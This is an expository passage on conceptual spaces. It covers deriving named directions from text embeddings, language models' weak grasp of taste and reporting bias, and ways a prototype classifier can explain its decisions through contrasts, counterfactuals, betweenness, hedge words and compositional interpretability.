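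Each film then has a list of thousands of weights, most of them zero. The angle between two lists, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, measures how different the films are. Multidimensional scaling turned these differences into spaces with 20, 50, 100 or 200 dimensions. Rating studies use the same procedure with people's ratings in place of the angles, and in both cases the resulting axes have no names.

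### One direction per word

To name directions in the film space, Derrac and Schockaert started with 22,903 adjectives, nouns and short phrases from the reviews. For each term, they divided the films into those whose reviews contained it and those whose reviews did not. A linear support vector machine, a program that looks for the flat boundary that best separates two groups of points, then found a boundary

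$$w\cdot x+b=0.$$

The vector $w$ is perpendicular to the boundary and points towards the films with the term. For "scary", films get scarier in the direction of $w$, and $w\cdot x$ ranks all 15,000 films by scariness.

The program's input records only whether the word "scary" occurs in a film's reviews, not how scary the film is. The degree of scariness comes from the film's position in the space. A film ranks high if its reviews resemble those of many films that reviewers have called scary. The input is crude, since one occurrence is enough, and a review that calls a film "not scary at all" counts the same as one that calls it "very scary".

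Many terms don't correspond to any direction. Derrac and Schockaert measured how well each boundary separated its two groups using Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. They kept terms with a kappa of at least 0.5 as candidates and chose the highest-scoring one first. They then repeatedly added the candidate whose direction was least similar to any already chosen, until they had twice as many directions as the space had dimensions. Finally, they assigned each other term with a kappa of at least 0.1 to the nearest chosen direction and averaged the directions in each group. The group for "scary", for example, includes "shivers", "chills" and "frightening".

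These directions are less independent than the dimensions of colour space. They are not at right angles to each other, and because there are more directions than the space has dimensions, some of a film's scores must follow from the others. Moving a film along one direction also changes its scores on many of the others.

The names are also less reliable than the directions. One direction in the film space had the label "second viewing", and its group included "intriguing", "enigmatic" and "a puzzle". The direction captured a real quality of films such as *Inception*, probably because reviewers recommend watching a puzzling film twice, but the label describes that quality poorly. The wine space had no direction for tannin, body or acidity, three of the main ways wines differ. The closest direction to tannin was "dark fruits", which correlates with it.

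Derrac and Schockaert tested the labels by asking people which of four statements best described how one well-known film differed from another. Two statements used directions from the space, one used word weights alone, and one came from the Tag Genome, a database based on tags assigned by film viewers. Excluding "I don't know" answers, people chose the Tag Genome's statement half the time, one of the two from the space 36 percent of the time, and the one from word weights 6 percent of the time. When they chose the word-weight statement, it often named a character or an actor. The space thus captured many relevant differences without human tags, but viewers' tags described them better.

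### Arguing from betweenness and order

Derrac and Schockaert also used the spaces to build classifiers that follow two patterns of argument. In the first, an item belongs to a category because it lies between two known members. If undergraduates and doctoral students are both exempt from a tax, master's students probably are too. This inference is valid if the category is convex in the space.

In a space with many dimensions, an item rarely lies exactly between two others, so the program looks for the two known members whose connecting line passes closest to the new item, provided that the item's projection onto the line falls between them. In the place space, "veterinarian" lies roughly between "animal shelter" and "emergency room", and the program correctly assigned it to professional places. A classifier that used only the most similar place compared it with "photography lab" and classified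 it as a shop. Two places can support a conclusion even if neither is very similar to the new one.

The second pattern is a fortiori reasoning, or arguing that something holds "all the more so". Suppose film $c$ is a horror film and film $d$ is not. The step from $d$ to $c$ then points towards horror. If $b$ is a horror film and the step from $b$ to a new film $a$ points in nearly the same direction, $a$ should also be a horror film. These directions need not have names. A related program learns rules that use named directions, such as "if a film is scarier than *The Shining*, it is a horror film". Each rule has at most five conditions, and a film that narrowly misses a condition still gets partial credit. The rules use only the order of the films along each direction, not the distances between them. This fits a later recommendation in Schockaert and Jameel's *Plausible Reasoning Based on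 Qualitative Entity Embeddings* to reason with qualitative abstractions of vector spaces.

The results varied by subject. Derrac and Schockaert tested the methods on 93 categories of place using F1, which combines the share of a category's members that a program finds with the share of its assignments that are correct. In 100 dimensions, F1 was 0.37 for the method based on the most similar place and 0.40 for both betweenness and the a fortiori method. These gains were small but statistically significant. A standard support vector machine scored 0.36 in the same space and 0.21 on the raw word weights.

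These figures don't show that convexity is why betweenness worked. A simpler method, which accepted any item close to the line through two members even if it lay beyond one of them, did slightly better at 0.41. Convexity gives no reason to expect that result. Closeness to such a line may just be a good measure of similarity.

For films, the betweenness and a fortiori methods were too slow. The readable rules reached an F1 of at most 0.58 for genres in 100 dimensions, compared with 0.62 for a support vector machine, whose decisions are hard to read. The gap was larger for specific keywords such as "beach", at 0.28 compared with 0.36. There was some evidence that the named directions helped, since a decision tree, which tests one number at a time, usually classified films and wines better using scores on those directions than using the raw coordinates.

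The Cardiff group and its collaborators later worked on the shortage of examples. *Learning Conceptual Space Representations of Interrelated Concepts* (2018) points out that a space often has hundreds of dimensions while a concept has only a few known members, and uses a second space to compensate. For example, "train station" is a concept in a space of places but a single point in a space of place types, so its neighbours in the second space provide additional information about it. *Modelling Semantic Categories using Conceptual Neighborhood* (2019) predicts from text which categories border on each other, and uses these neighbours to find more members of small categories.

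The directions are also useful for reasoning about whole concepts. In *Inductive Reasoning about Ontologies Using Conceptual Spaces*, Bouraoui, Jameel and Schockaert derive interpretable features for each type of entity, such as people or countries. They then use Bayesian inference to estimate how plausible it is that a concept has a property known to hold for other concepts.

### Why perceptual features are hard to get from text

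Genres and themes suit this method because reviewers write about them, but people rarely write down what everybody can see or taste. *Extracting Conceptual Spaces from LLMs Using Prototype Embeddings* (Kumar, Chatterjee and Schockaert, 2025) gives the example of bananas, drawing on a 2021 study by Cory Paik and colleagues. "Green banana" is more common in text than "yellow banana", although most bananas people see are yellow. Writers mention the colour when it is unusual, so a program that learned colours from word counts would represent bananas as typically green.

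Researchers call this reporting bias. More text doesn't remove it, since a larger collection mentions green bananas in about the same proportion. A model has to use indirect evidence, such as recipes that call for a ripe banana or descriptions of other things as banana-yellow. Larger language models seem to do this better. *Cabbage Sweeter than Cake?* (Chatterjee, Gajbhiye and Schockaert, 2023) cites a 2022 study in which the effects of reporting bias on colour largely disappeared in the newest models of the time.

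Chatterjee and colleagues tested whether the same was true of taste. They used ratings of 590 foods for sweetness, saltiness, sourness, bitterness, umami and fattiness. Twelve assessors had rated the foods over eight months, after 55 hours of training. Taste is a hard test because people use taste words mainly for extreme cases. Writers often describe bananas as sweet but rarely discuss whether chicken is sweeter than cheese.

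For each food, they gave GPT-3 a sentence such as "apple tastes sweet", then ranked the foods by the probability that the model assigned to the last word. For sweetness, the largest version of GPT-3 achieved a rank correlation of 0.55 with the assessors, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. It reached 0.63 for saltiness but only 0.33 for sourness and 0.27 for bitterness.

Some of GPT-3's errors were bizarre. Of the 590 foods, the assessors ranked fruit cake 41st for sweetness and cooked green cabbage 512th, while GPT-3 ranked the cake 265th and the cabbage 49th. Reporting bias may explain this, because the probability of a word measures how likely someone is to write it, not how sweet the food is. Few people write that cake tastes sweet, but the sweetness of cooked cabbage is worth mentioning.

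DeBERTa, which is two to three orders of magnitude smaller than the largest GPT-3, did better on most dimensions. Chatterjee and colleagues fine-tuned it on about 51,000 examples of whether a concept has a property. It scored 0.69 on sweetness, although its training examples included no properties related to sweetness. It also did better than GPT-3 on saltiness, sourness and fattiness, but much worse on umami, and it scored 0.25 on bitterness. So part of GPT-3's difficulty came from how it was questioned, and a model can learn to report properties from examples about other properties.

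The quality of these examples mattered a lot. Another small model reached only 0.27 for sweetness when trained on two existing collections of general statements, but 0.60 when trained on 109,000 pairs of concepts and properties generated by ChatGPT. Success on one feature also didn't carry over to all others. DeBERTa correctly identified the larger of two things in 94 percent of cases, but its ranking of 49 household objects by mass was slightly worse than random.

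When asked for the whole ranking, neither ChatGPT nor GPT-4 could produce a list of all 590 foods. On a set of 50, ChatGPT's ranking was not consistently better than a random order. On shorter lists of physical objects, GPT-4 put 99 percent of pairs in the right order for height and size and 85 percent for mass. But it omitted some objects and repeated others, so Chatterjee and colleagues had to repair its lists by hand.

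### Comparing two items at a time

A model that can't order 590 foods may still correctly identify which of two is sweeter, such as a banana or a cucumber. Kumar, Chatterjee and Schockaert tested pairwise comparisons like this in *Ranking Entities Along Conceptual Space Dimensions with LLMs* (2024). In their later paper, Kumar and colleagues report that a version of Llama 3 fine-tuned on such comparisons outperformed the smaller models of the earlier kind. Training on some perceptual features also improved its answers about others it wasn't trained on.

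Pairwise questions have two drawbacks. First, they can require many comparisons, since 590 foods form 173,755 pairs for each dimension. A sorting program could use only about 5,000 of these, but a single wrong answer could then place a food far from its correct position. Second, the answers give only an order, while a conceptual space needs distances. They can show that cake is sweeter than bread and bread is sweeter than cabbage, but not which difference is larger.

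### A description as a direction

Kumar and colleagues wanted coordinates that a program could compute from a single item. Their method, ProtoSim, uses the same language model to produce vectors for both the food and the feature. To get a vector for a banana, they give the model the prompt "The description of the term 'food item banana' in one word is", then take its internal representation at the end of the prompt and rescale it to length 1. The words "food item" distinguish, for example, the fruit "orange" from the colour.

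For sweetness, they embed a description of a typical sweet thing, "a very sweet food". The coordinate of a food $e$ on a feature $f$ is the dot product of the two vectors:

$$\text{score}(e,f)=\mathrm{emb}(e)\cdot\mathrm{emb}(f)$$

So the description serves as a direction, like the vector $w$ in the film space, but nobody has to divide the foods into two groups first. For 590 foods, the program needs 590 food vectors and one vector per feature.

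Without further training, this hardly works. The model places descriptions such as "a very sweet food" in a different part of its space from the names of foods, so the dot products contain little information about taste. Kumar and colleagues therefore fine-tuned the model to bring each description closer to the things it describes.

Their training set has 123 properties, generated with the language model GPT-4o and checked by hand. Each comes with seven examples and four properties that the examples lack. For "long river", the examples include the Nile, the Amazon and the Yangtze. The four wrong properties are "short river", "polluted river", "dry river" and, as one that makes no sense for rivers, "small city". Let $c$ be the average of the seven example vectors, $f_0$ the right property and $f_1$ to $f_4$ the wrong ones. The classification loss for the property is

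$$-\log\frac{\exp\big(\mathrm{emb}(f_0)\cdot c/T\big)}{\sum_{k=0}^{4}\exp\big(\mathrm{emb}(f_k)\cdot c/T\big)}$$

with $T=0.25$. The fraction is the probability that a simple classifier would assign to the right property. In an invented case, the dot product is 0.8 for "long river" and 0.5 for each of the four others. The probability is then 45 percent and the loss 0.79. If training moves these values to 0.9 and 0.3, the probability rises to 73 percent and the loss falls to 0.31.

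The second loss uses pairs of items whose order is known:

$$\sigma\big(-\alpha\,y\,(\mathrm{emb}(e_1)-\mathrm{emb}(e_2))\cdot\mathrm{emb}(f)\big)$$

Here $y$ is 1 if $e_1$ should rank above $e_2$ and −1 if it should rank below, $\alpha$ is 10, and $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$. Suppose one rock should rank above another for shininess. If their scores are 0.6 and 0.4, the loss is $\sigma(-2)$, or 0.12. If the scores are swapped, the loss is 0.88. The total loss is the average classification loss plus a quarter of the average ranking loss. When Kumar and colleagues tested the model on taste, they took the pairs only from rocks, smells and music.

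### How well the coordinates match human ratings

The main test is to decide which of two foods ranks higher on a dimension, so random guessing would be right 50 percent of the time. The table shows the results for Llama3-8B, a model with eight billion parameters. The last column gives the correlation between the scores and the human ratings over all 590 foods, after training with both losses.

| Dimension | Before fine-tuning | Classification loss | Both losses | Correlation with ratings |
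|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sweetness | 55.6% | 77.6% | 78.2% | 0.75 |
| Saltiness | 57.6% | 78.8% | 79.1% | 0.62 |
| Sourness | 50.6% | 70.3% | 70.0% | 0.56 |
| Bitterness | 47.1% | 64.4% | 60.6% | 0.28 |
| Umami | 62.1% | 70.3% | 72.9% | 0.52 |
| Fattiness | 48.2% | 72.6% | 75.0% | 0.56 |

Fine-tuning on the 123 properties raised the average from 53.5 to 72.4 percent. Most of these properties have nothing to do with taste, so the model probably already had the relevant information about foods, and training made it accessible through the descriptions. Rotating the descriptions towards the examples without changing the model gave only 54.6 percent, even with 5,670 descriptions. Kumar and colleagues generated 517 properties but used 123, because accuracy peaked at around 100 to 150 properties and then fell.

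The ranking loss added almost nothing to average accuracy, which was 72.6 percent with both losses. The only statistically significant change on any single dimension was the drop for bitterness. Each dimension had only 340 test pairs, so differences of two or three points between methods mean little. The same applies to the comparison with pairwise questions, where the best fine-tuned model, with 24 billion parameters, averaged 71.9 percent. The dot product was therefore about as accurate and needed a small fraction of the computation.

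A correlation of 0.75 for sweetness means the scores account for a little over half of the variation in the ratings. The model separated clearly sweet foods from clearly unsweet ones well, except for chestnut purée, but had trouble in the middle of the scale. It rated coffee with sugar much too sweet and cola not sweet enough. The correlation for bitterness, 0.28, is too low for an explanation that cites a food's bitterness to be of much use.

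Results were more uneven outside taste. For 30 types of rock, the correlation was 0.71 for lightness of colour but 0.01 for roughness. For smells, it was 0.49 for pleasantness and 0.01 for familiarity. The networks that predicted coordinates from photographs also had difficulty with roughness, although they received images of the rocks' surfaces and this model receives only a name.

Other evidence suggests that language models represent some features much better than others. Xu and colleagues compared the vectors from Llama 3 70B with human ratings for 52 pairs of a category and a feature, such as animals and speed. The rank correlation exceeded 0.5 for 48 of them, and the median was 0.82. In the odd-one-out task, however, the vectors failed most often when people had chosen by colour or texture. One possible reason is that people often write about the speed of animals but seldom about the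 texture of a particular object.

Kumar and colleagues also put the pairwise questions directly to GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from April 2025. On taste, it did slightly worse on average than Llama3-8B with the dot product, and on smells, it did worse than a larger open model with the same method. It was much more accurate on factual attributes, such as river length and country population. On two sets of factual attributes from Wikidata, an open database, it scored 81 and 89 percent, compared with 66 and 69 percent for Llama3-8B with the dot product. On the size of objects, GPT-4.1 scored 98 percent and Llama3-8B scored 75 percent. A designer who needs such attributes would probably do better with a strong model or a database. The comparison on taste may also be different with newer models.

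### Does "sweetness" measure only sweetness?

A direction can rank foods fairly well by sweetness and still measure something else, such as how much a food is like a dessert. That direction would also place cake above cabbage. The test pairs can't distinguish the two properties if the sweeter food in each pair is also more like a dessert.

The problem is easiest to see with seed words, a common way of finding directions. A researcher picks some examples with a high value and some with a low one, and subtracts the average vector of the low group from that of the high group. Suppose an invented space has dimensions for sweetness and yellowness, and the researcher uses banana, at (8, 9), as the sweet example and cucumber, at (2, 1), as the other. The difference is (6, 8), so the "sweetness" direction depends more on yellowness than on sweetness. A lemon at (2, 9) scores $6\cdot2+8\cdot9=84$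 and a strawberry at (8, 0) scores 48, so the lemon is wrongly ranked as sweeter.

Adding the strawberry to the sweet examples and the lemon to the others changes the direction to (6, −0.5), which is almost pure sweetness. This works because both groups now contain yellow foods. In a real embedding, which may have thousands of dimensions, the researcher doesn't know which other qualities the examples share. Kumar and colleagues cite studies from 2021 and 2024 that found such directions unreliable and highly sensitive to the choice of seeds.

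With a description, there is no need to choose examples, and "a very sweet food" doesn't mention yellow. But the direction still depends on everything the model associates with the phrase and with its individual words. Kumar and colleagues found that a single word often had too much influence on a score. The model overestimated the saltiness of "radish with salt" and the fattiness of "broccoli with cream". It also gave the piece of music "Soul Position – Priceless" a high score for transcendence, presumably because of the word "soul".

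Kumar and colleagues tested embeddings on 500 recipe requests, each with five dishes to choose from, by selecting the dish whose vector was closest to the request. This worked well for requests such as "diabetes-friendly cookies", but was right in only 67.6 percent of cases overall, compared with 89.4 percent for the ordinary Llama3-8B when asked the question directly. Asked for a low-fat clam chowder, the embedding model chose a low-fat crab chowder over a lighter clam chowder because the crab dish shared more words with the request. For a snack to eat after exercise, it chose a protein smoothie.

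It also had trouble with negation, in requests such as "without cranberry sauce" or "lactose-free", probably because phrases containing "cranberry sauce" get similar vectors whether or not "without" comes first. The same problem arose in a simpler form with film reviews, where "not scary" counted as evidence that a film was scary. For someone who can't digest lactose, a wrong answer about it matters more than a misjudged degree of sweetness.

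Even directions that measured exactly the properties they are named after would not be enough to form a conceptual space. The scores for sweetness and saltiness come from different descriptions, so a difference of 0.1 may not be equally large on both scales. Combining them into one distance therefore requires salience weights from another source. Kumar and colleagues expect a space of their six taste dimensions to predict people's similarity judgements better than the original embeddings do, but they leave the test to future work.

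Users can check a "sweetness" score against a modest number of human ratings, provided that the foods separate sweetness from properties that usually accompany it. For example, cooked carrots are fairly sweet but not a dessert, while unsweetened cocoa smells like a dessert but isn't sweet. If the scores agree with the ratings for foods like these, the name is probably accurate. If cocoa scores higher than carrots, the direction needs to be renamed or replaced.

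## How a position in the space becomes an explanation

A program has classified a fruit with a sweetness of 5 and a sourness of 6 as an orange, using the same prototypes as before: lemon at (2, 9), orange at (6, 5) and banana at (8, 1). If someone asks why, the program can calculate several answers from these positions. Some are more informative than others, and some depend on choices that have little to do with the fruit.

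### Five explanations for one orange

The simplest answer is the nearest prototype. The program computes the distance from the fruit to each prototype and prints "This is an orange because it is 1.4 from a typical orange, while the next closest prototype, the lemon, is 4.2 away." Mentioning the lemon tells the user how close the decision was. Amel (2019), in *From Shallow to Deep Interactions Between Knowledge Representation, Reasoning and Machine Learning*, makes a similar suggestion for systems that store many prototypes, which can explain a decision by listing the most relevant ones. (Kay R. Amel is the pen name of a French working group.)

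Some items aren't close to any prototype. Banaee and colleagues mention the hippogriff, a creature in the Harry Potter books with the body of a horse and the head of an eagle. A program can describe such an item by finding the nearest prototype in each domain separately.

The fruit's distance of 1.4 from a typical orange measures how much they differ but not in what way, so a program can also break the distance down by dimension. Squared Euclidean distance is a sum with one term per dimension. From the fruit to the banana prototype, the terms are 9 for sweetness and 25 for sourness, so sourness accounts for 74 percent of the total. The program can print "This fruit is unlike a banana mainly because it is much sourer." The percentage depends on the distance formula. With city-block distance, the terms are 3 and 5, so sourness accounts for 63 percent.

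People who ask why something is an orange often want to know why it isn't some other fruit. For an explanation by contrast, the program needs the item $x$, the prototype $p$ of its class and the prototype $q$ of a rival. It compares the two squared distances one dimension at a time:

$$\|x-q\|^2-\|x-p\|^2=\sum_i\big[(x_i-q_i)^2-(x_i-p_i)^2\big]$$

Positive terms favour the orange. Against the lemon, sweetness and sourness contribute 8 each, so the program prints "This is an orange rather than a lemon because it is sweeter and less sour." Against the banana, sweetness contributes 8 and sourness 24, so the main reason for choosing the orange is that the fruit is more sour.

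A term can also be negative. When the lemon at (5, 9) is compared with the orange prototype, its sourness contributes 16 in favour of "lemon" and its sweetness contributes 8 against. A good explanation would mention both: "This is a lemon because it is very sour, although it is almost as sweet as an orange."

Reading these numbers as the importance of each quality assumes that the qualities are uncorrelated and well chosen, as Amel points out for linear models in general. Many fruits become sweeter and less sour as they ripen, so the two eights may be a single difference in ripeness that the program counts twice.

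The choice of rival also matters. *Similarity and Contrast on Conceptual Spaces for Pertinent Description Generation*, by Sileno, Bloch and colleagues, describes an experiment by the psychologist Amos Tversky in which people were asked which country was most similar to Austria. They most often chose Sweden when the other options were Hungary and Poland, both communist at the time. When Norway replaced Poland, they most often chose Hungary. People seem to have relied on whichever differences divided the options into groups. An explanation by contrast at least makes the comparison explicit.

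### The nearest lemon

A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the item that would alter its class. The program looks for the nearest point on the boundary with a rival:

$$x'=x+\frac{\|x-q\|^2-\|x-p\|^2}{2\,\|q-p\|^2}\,(q-p)$$

This moves the item in the direction from its own prototype to the rival's until it is equally far from both. The fruit's squared distance is 18 to the lemon prototype and 2 to the orange prototype, and the squared distance between the prototypes is 32, so the fraction is (18 − 2)/(2 × 32), or a quarter. The step from orange to lemon is (−4, 4), and a quarter of it takes the fruit from (5, 6) to (4, 7). The program can print "If this fruit were one unit less sweet and one unit sourer, it would be on the border between orange and lemon." The nearest point on the banana boundary is (6.6, 2.8), which is 3.6 away, compared with 1.4 for the lemon boundary.

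Counterfactuals are not unique. The fruit also reaches the lemon boundary if only its sourness rises to 8 or only its sweetness falls to 3. In Euclidean distance, both changes have a length of 2, compared with 1.4 for the move to (4, 7), but they are easier to understand because each involves only one quality. In city-block distance, all three changes have a length of 2, as does a change to any other boundary point between (3, 6) and (5, 8). The designer has to decide which change to show the user.

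The formula can also give a wrong answer when there are more than two prototypes. If someone asks how a typical lemon could become a banana, it returns (5, 5), the midpoint between the two prototypes, but that point lies in the orange region. The program must require the new point to be at least as close to the banana prototype as to every other prototype, which gives (5.4, 2.2).

Even a correct counterfactual may be poor advice. *Towards Compositional Interpretability for XAI* (Tull, Lorenz and colleagues, 2024) discusses a bank that tells a rejected applicant that a salary £5,000 higher and two pets would have secured the loan. This may be true of the bank's model, but buying pets wouldn't make the applicant more likely to repay, and changing one thing in real life usually changes others. Similarly, the counterfactual for the orange describes the classifier's boundary, but adding acid to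 a real orange wouldn't make it a lemon.

### Between two known oranges

An explanation by betweenness uses known cases instead of prototypes. If the program has stored a Seville orange at (4, 6.5) and a navel orange at (6, 5.5), it can print "This is an orange because it lies halfway between a Seville orange and a navel orange." The argument works only if the region of oranges is convex, so it holds with Euclidean distance but can fail with city-block distance.

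Like Derrac and Schockaert's classifier, the program can also accept items that are only close to the line between two cases. For cases $a$ and $b$, it finds the nearest point on the line:

$$a+\lambda\,(b-a),\qquad \lambda=\frac{(x-a)\cdot(b-a)}{\|b-a\|^2}$$

This point lies between the two cases if $\lambda$ is from 0 to 1. A fruit at (5, 6.5) has a $\lambda$ of 0.4 and is 0.45 from the line. Convexity guarantees only that points on the line between the two oranges are in the orange region, so the region could in principle end before it reaches the fruit. The program should therefore describe the fruit as "roughly between" the two oranges and treat the argument as plausible but not certain.

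### Turning coordinates into words

Few people know what a sourness of 6 tastes like, so an explanation needs words such as "sour". Such words don't correspond to fixed ranges of numbers, because a coffee can be cold at a temperature at which a beer is warm. In *From conceptual spaces to predicates*, Dessalles (2015) proposed that speakers produce many descriptions by contrasting an object with a prototype at the moment of speaking. The resulting judgements, such as "this book is not a textbook", may last no longer than the conversation.

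Sileno and colleagues apply this idea to the phrase "red dog". The colour of a red dog is closer to what we ordinarily call brown. They suggest that a describer first finds the nearest prototype, "dog", then subtracts it from this particular dog and names the difference. Books have no typical colour to subtract, so "red" in "red book" describes the book's actual colour.

To test this, they averaged nine common fur colours and subtracted the average from a reddish-brown dog. The result was near red but closer to magenta. The formula is probably the cause, though they attribute the result to an incomplete model of colour. The formula treats hues as arrows on a circle and takes the direction of the difference between two arrows. That direction is always a quarter of a circle away from the arrows' midpoint, so any fur slightly redder than average would come out as magenta, however small the difference.

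A later paper has a simpler method for dimensions that form a line. Sileno, Bloch and colleagues, in *Computing Contrast on Conceptual Spaces*, divide the difference between an object $o$ and the prototype $p$ by half the range of values in the relevant category:

$$c=\frac{o-p}{\rho}$$

They call this range the frame. The division lets the same word apply on very different scales, as in "small molecule" and "small galaxy". For coffee, they split the scale from −1 to 1 into three equal parts, "cold", "OK" and "hot". Because typical temperatures vary, the result is an interval of width $2\sigma/\rho$ around $c$, where $\sigma$ is how far a typical value can be from the prototype. The strength of a word is the share of the interval that falls in its part of the scale.

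In an invented example, the typical coffee is 65 °C, the frame runs from 50 to 80 °C, and anything within 5 °C of typical is normal. A coffee at 72 °C has a $c$ of 0.47 and an interval from 0.13 to 0.80. Seventy percent of this interval lies in the top third of the scale, so "hot" applies with a strength of 0.7 and "OK" with 0.3.

The word the program chooses depends heavily on the frame. The fruit at (5, 6) has one unit more sourness than the typical orange. If oranges vary by two units in either direction, $c$ is 0.5 and the program calls it a sour orange. If they vary by four, $c$ is 0.25 and the program treats it as an ordinary orange. Its sourness is close to the middle of the full scale from 0 to 10 used to compare all fruit.

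An error in the paper's own example also shows that a factor of two is enough to change whether the program describes apples as sweet. Sileno and colleagues use the fruit space of Bechberger and Kühnberger, where sweetness ranges from 0 to 0.70 and the centre of "apple" is at 0.475. They report a contrast of 0.2 for the apple and conclude that apples are nearly neutral on every dimension. But their formula gives $(0.475-0.35)/0.35$, or 0.36, which is in the top third. All the sweetness values in their table are consistent with dividing by the whole range instead of half of it.

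Comparing a fruit with a different group can also be useful. By the same formula, a Granny Smith scores −0.6 for sweetness among apples and 0.14 among all the fruits. The program could truthfully call it unsweet for an apple and average for a fruit, as long as it states the comparison.

### "Very" and "quite"

Lewis and Lawry (2014), in *A Label Semantics Approach to Linguistic Hedges*, give formulas for hedges, words such as "very" and "quite" that narrow or widen the meaning of another word. They assume that an object counts as sour if its distance $d$ from a typical sour thing is at most some threshold. Nobody knows exactly where other people set the threshold, so Lewis and Lawry define $\mu$, the degree to which "sour" fits, as the probability that the threshold is at least $d$.

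The threshold for "very sour" can't be wider than the one for "sour". Take thresholds for "sour" that are equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. Given a threshold $\varepsilon$ for "sour", the one for "very sour" is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to $\varepsilon$, so it exceeds $d$ with probability $1-d/\varepsilon$. Averaging over all values of $\varepsilon$ above $d$ gives

$$\int_d^1\Big(1-\frac d\varepsilon\Big)\,d\varepsilon=1-d+d\ln d.$$

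Since $\mu=1-d$ here, this is the same as Lewis and Lawry's general formula for "very". They use "quite" in the sense of "more or less", with a threshold at least as wide as the original, which gives a second formula:

$$\mu_{\text{very}}=\mu+(1-\mu)\ln(1-\mu),\qquad \mu_{\text{quite}}=\mu-\mu\ln\mu$$

In the fruit space, suppose that typical sourness is 10 and that the threshold for "sour" is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 8 units. The degrees are then:

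| Sourness | "Quite sour" | "Sour" | "Very sour" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.15 |
| 7 | 0.92 | 0.63 | 0.26 |
| 9 | 0.99 | 0.88 | 0.62 |

A program should choose the strongest phrase whose degree reaches a set minimum. If it chose the phrase with the highest degree, it would call everything "quite" something, because "quite sour" is the weakest claim and so always has the highest degree. With a minimum of 0.6, the fruits in the table are quite sour, sour and very sour, in that order.

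Lotfi Zadeh, the founder of fuzzy set theory, had earlier proposed squaring the degree for "very" and taking its square root for "quite". For a degree of 0.50, this gives 0.25 and 0.71. Critics consider Zadeh's formulas arbitrary, while Lewis and Lawry's at least follow from an assumption about thresholds, though that assumption is not evidence about how people speak. In both versions, a perfectly typical sour fruit is also fully "very sour". Some researchers object because adding "very" to a database search should reduce the number of results. Lewis and Lawry can meet this objection by shrinking the set of prototypes.

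### When an explanation is faithful

If the program classified the fruit by comparing distances to prototypes, its explanations by prototype and by contrast are both faithful. The terms of the contrast add up to the difference that decided between the two classes. The explanation by betweenness is not faithful, because the program never used the Seville or the navel orange. The sentence about them is a sound argument for the class, but it doesn't describe how the program chose it. The same sentence would be faithful for a classifier that reasons from betweenness, such as Derrac and Schockaert's.

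A model's outputs aren't always enough to tell these cases apart. Suppose there are only two classes, and a second classifier has its lemon prototype at (3, 8) and its orange prototype at (5, 6). Its boundary is the same line as before, so the two classifiers classify every fruit the same way and give the same counterfactuals. But the fruit at (5, 6) is a perfectly typical orange for the second classifier, while for the first it is 1.4 away from the orange prototype. A user can therefore check a counterfactual by trying it out, but checking an explanation by prototype requires looking inside the program.

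The risk is greater if the space is used only to explain another model. Suppose a neural network classifies any fruit with a sourness above 7 as a lemon, regardless of sweetness, and someone fits the lemon and orange prototypes to its decisions. If sweet fruits are rarely sour, the space and the network will classify most fruits the same way, including the one at (5, 6). But an explanation based on the space would attribute half of that fruit's classification to sweetness, which the network didn't use. It would also put the lemon boundary for that fruit at a sourness of 8 instead of 7.

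Testing the changed fruit on the original model reveals this error. Lowering the sweetness to 2 moves the fruit into the lemon region of the space, but the network does not classify it as a lemon. Such tests are harder with photographs, because an altered picture may be unlike anything in the training data, and the network's response may reveal little about how it classifies ordinary pictures.

Tull and colleagues cite the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, who argues that explanations added to a model afterwards must be wrong in some cases. If such an explanation matched the model completely, it would be the model, and nobody would need the original. An explainer that is right 90 percent of the time is wrong for one person in ten, which is unacceptable when the decision concerns bail or a loan. This argument is strongest against explanations meant to replace the model. A statement about a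 single decision can leave out most of the model and still be true. But in the example above, the statement about sweetness was false, and a high rate of agreement on labels would not have revealed the error.

### Compositional interpretability

Tull and colleagues formalize the requirement that an explanation refer to the actual parts of a computation. They draw a model as a diagram in which wires stand for variables and boxes stand for the processes that connect them. An abstract interpretation gives wires and boxes names, such as "brightness". A concrete interpretation also gives meanings to particular values, such as dark for 0 and bright for 1. A model is compositionally interpretable if every wire and box has a name. Preferably, the values on the wires have meanings too.

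The fruit classifier passes easily. Its wires carry sweetness, sourness, the three distances and the class. Three boxes compute the distances and a fourth picks the smallest. The quantum model of coloured shapes passes only in the weaker sense, because its colour domain has a name but most of the individual states in it have no readable meaning.

A complete diagram supports several kinds of explanation. If the box for "red" connects only to the colour wire, the diagram shows that sweetness has no influence on whether something counts as red. In an ordinary neural network, almost every input connects to every output, so the diagram doesn't rule out any influence. A user can also alter part of the diagram and watch the result, which Tull and colleagues call diagram surgery. For example, deleting the orange prototype changes the classification of the fruit at (5, 6) to lemon, which confirms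 that the prototype affected the result.

Their new proposal is the rewrite explanation, which works like a short proof. In a toy example, a model represents yellow bananas as sweet and anything sweet as tasty. Replacing "yellow banana" with "sweet" and then "sweet" with "tasty" explains why the model classifies a yellow banana as tasty. Designers can build the equations that allow these replacements into a model, encourage them during training or look for them afterwards. If the equations hold only approximately, the errors can add up over a long chain of replacements.

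However, the definition is too easy to satisfy as a test of faithfulness. Someone could draw an entire neural network as one box labeled "recognizes fruit", with a photograph as input and a class as output, and every part would have a name. Tull and colleagues acknowledge that black boxes have readable inputs and outputs, and they expect the main benefits from models with a rich internal structure. But the definition doesn't specify how detailed the diagram has to be. If a network estimates sweetness from photographs, a single box labeled "estimates sweetness" hides the step most likely to go wrong.

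The definition also doesn't require the names to be accurate. At the packing plant, the wire called "sweetness" might carry information about the colour of the crate, and the diagram would still be complete. Tull and colleagues leave open what counts as a "human-friendly" term and treat the interpretation as something that people add to a model. Compositional interpretability therefore lets people refer to the parts of a computation, but someone still has to check whether those parts measure what their names suggest.

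### Changing the weights or the scale

A faithful explanation can still depend on an arbitrary choice of salience weights. The table shows what happens to the explanations for (5, 6) if squared sweetness differences count double and squared sourness differences count half.

| Explanation | Weights 1, 1 | Weights 2, ½ |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest prototype | orange, at 1.41 | orange, at 1.58 |
| Share of sweetness in the contrast with lemon | 50% | 80% |
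| Nearest point on the lemon boundary | (4, 7) | (4, 7) |
| Boundary if only sourness changes | 8 | 11, off the scale |
| Boundary if only sweetness changes | 3 | 3.75 |
| Halfway between the two known oranges | yes | yes |

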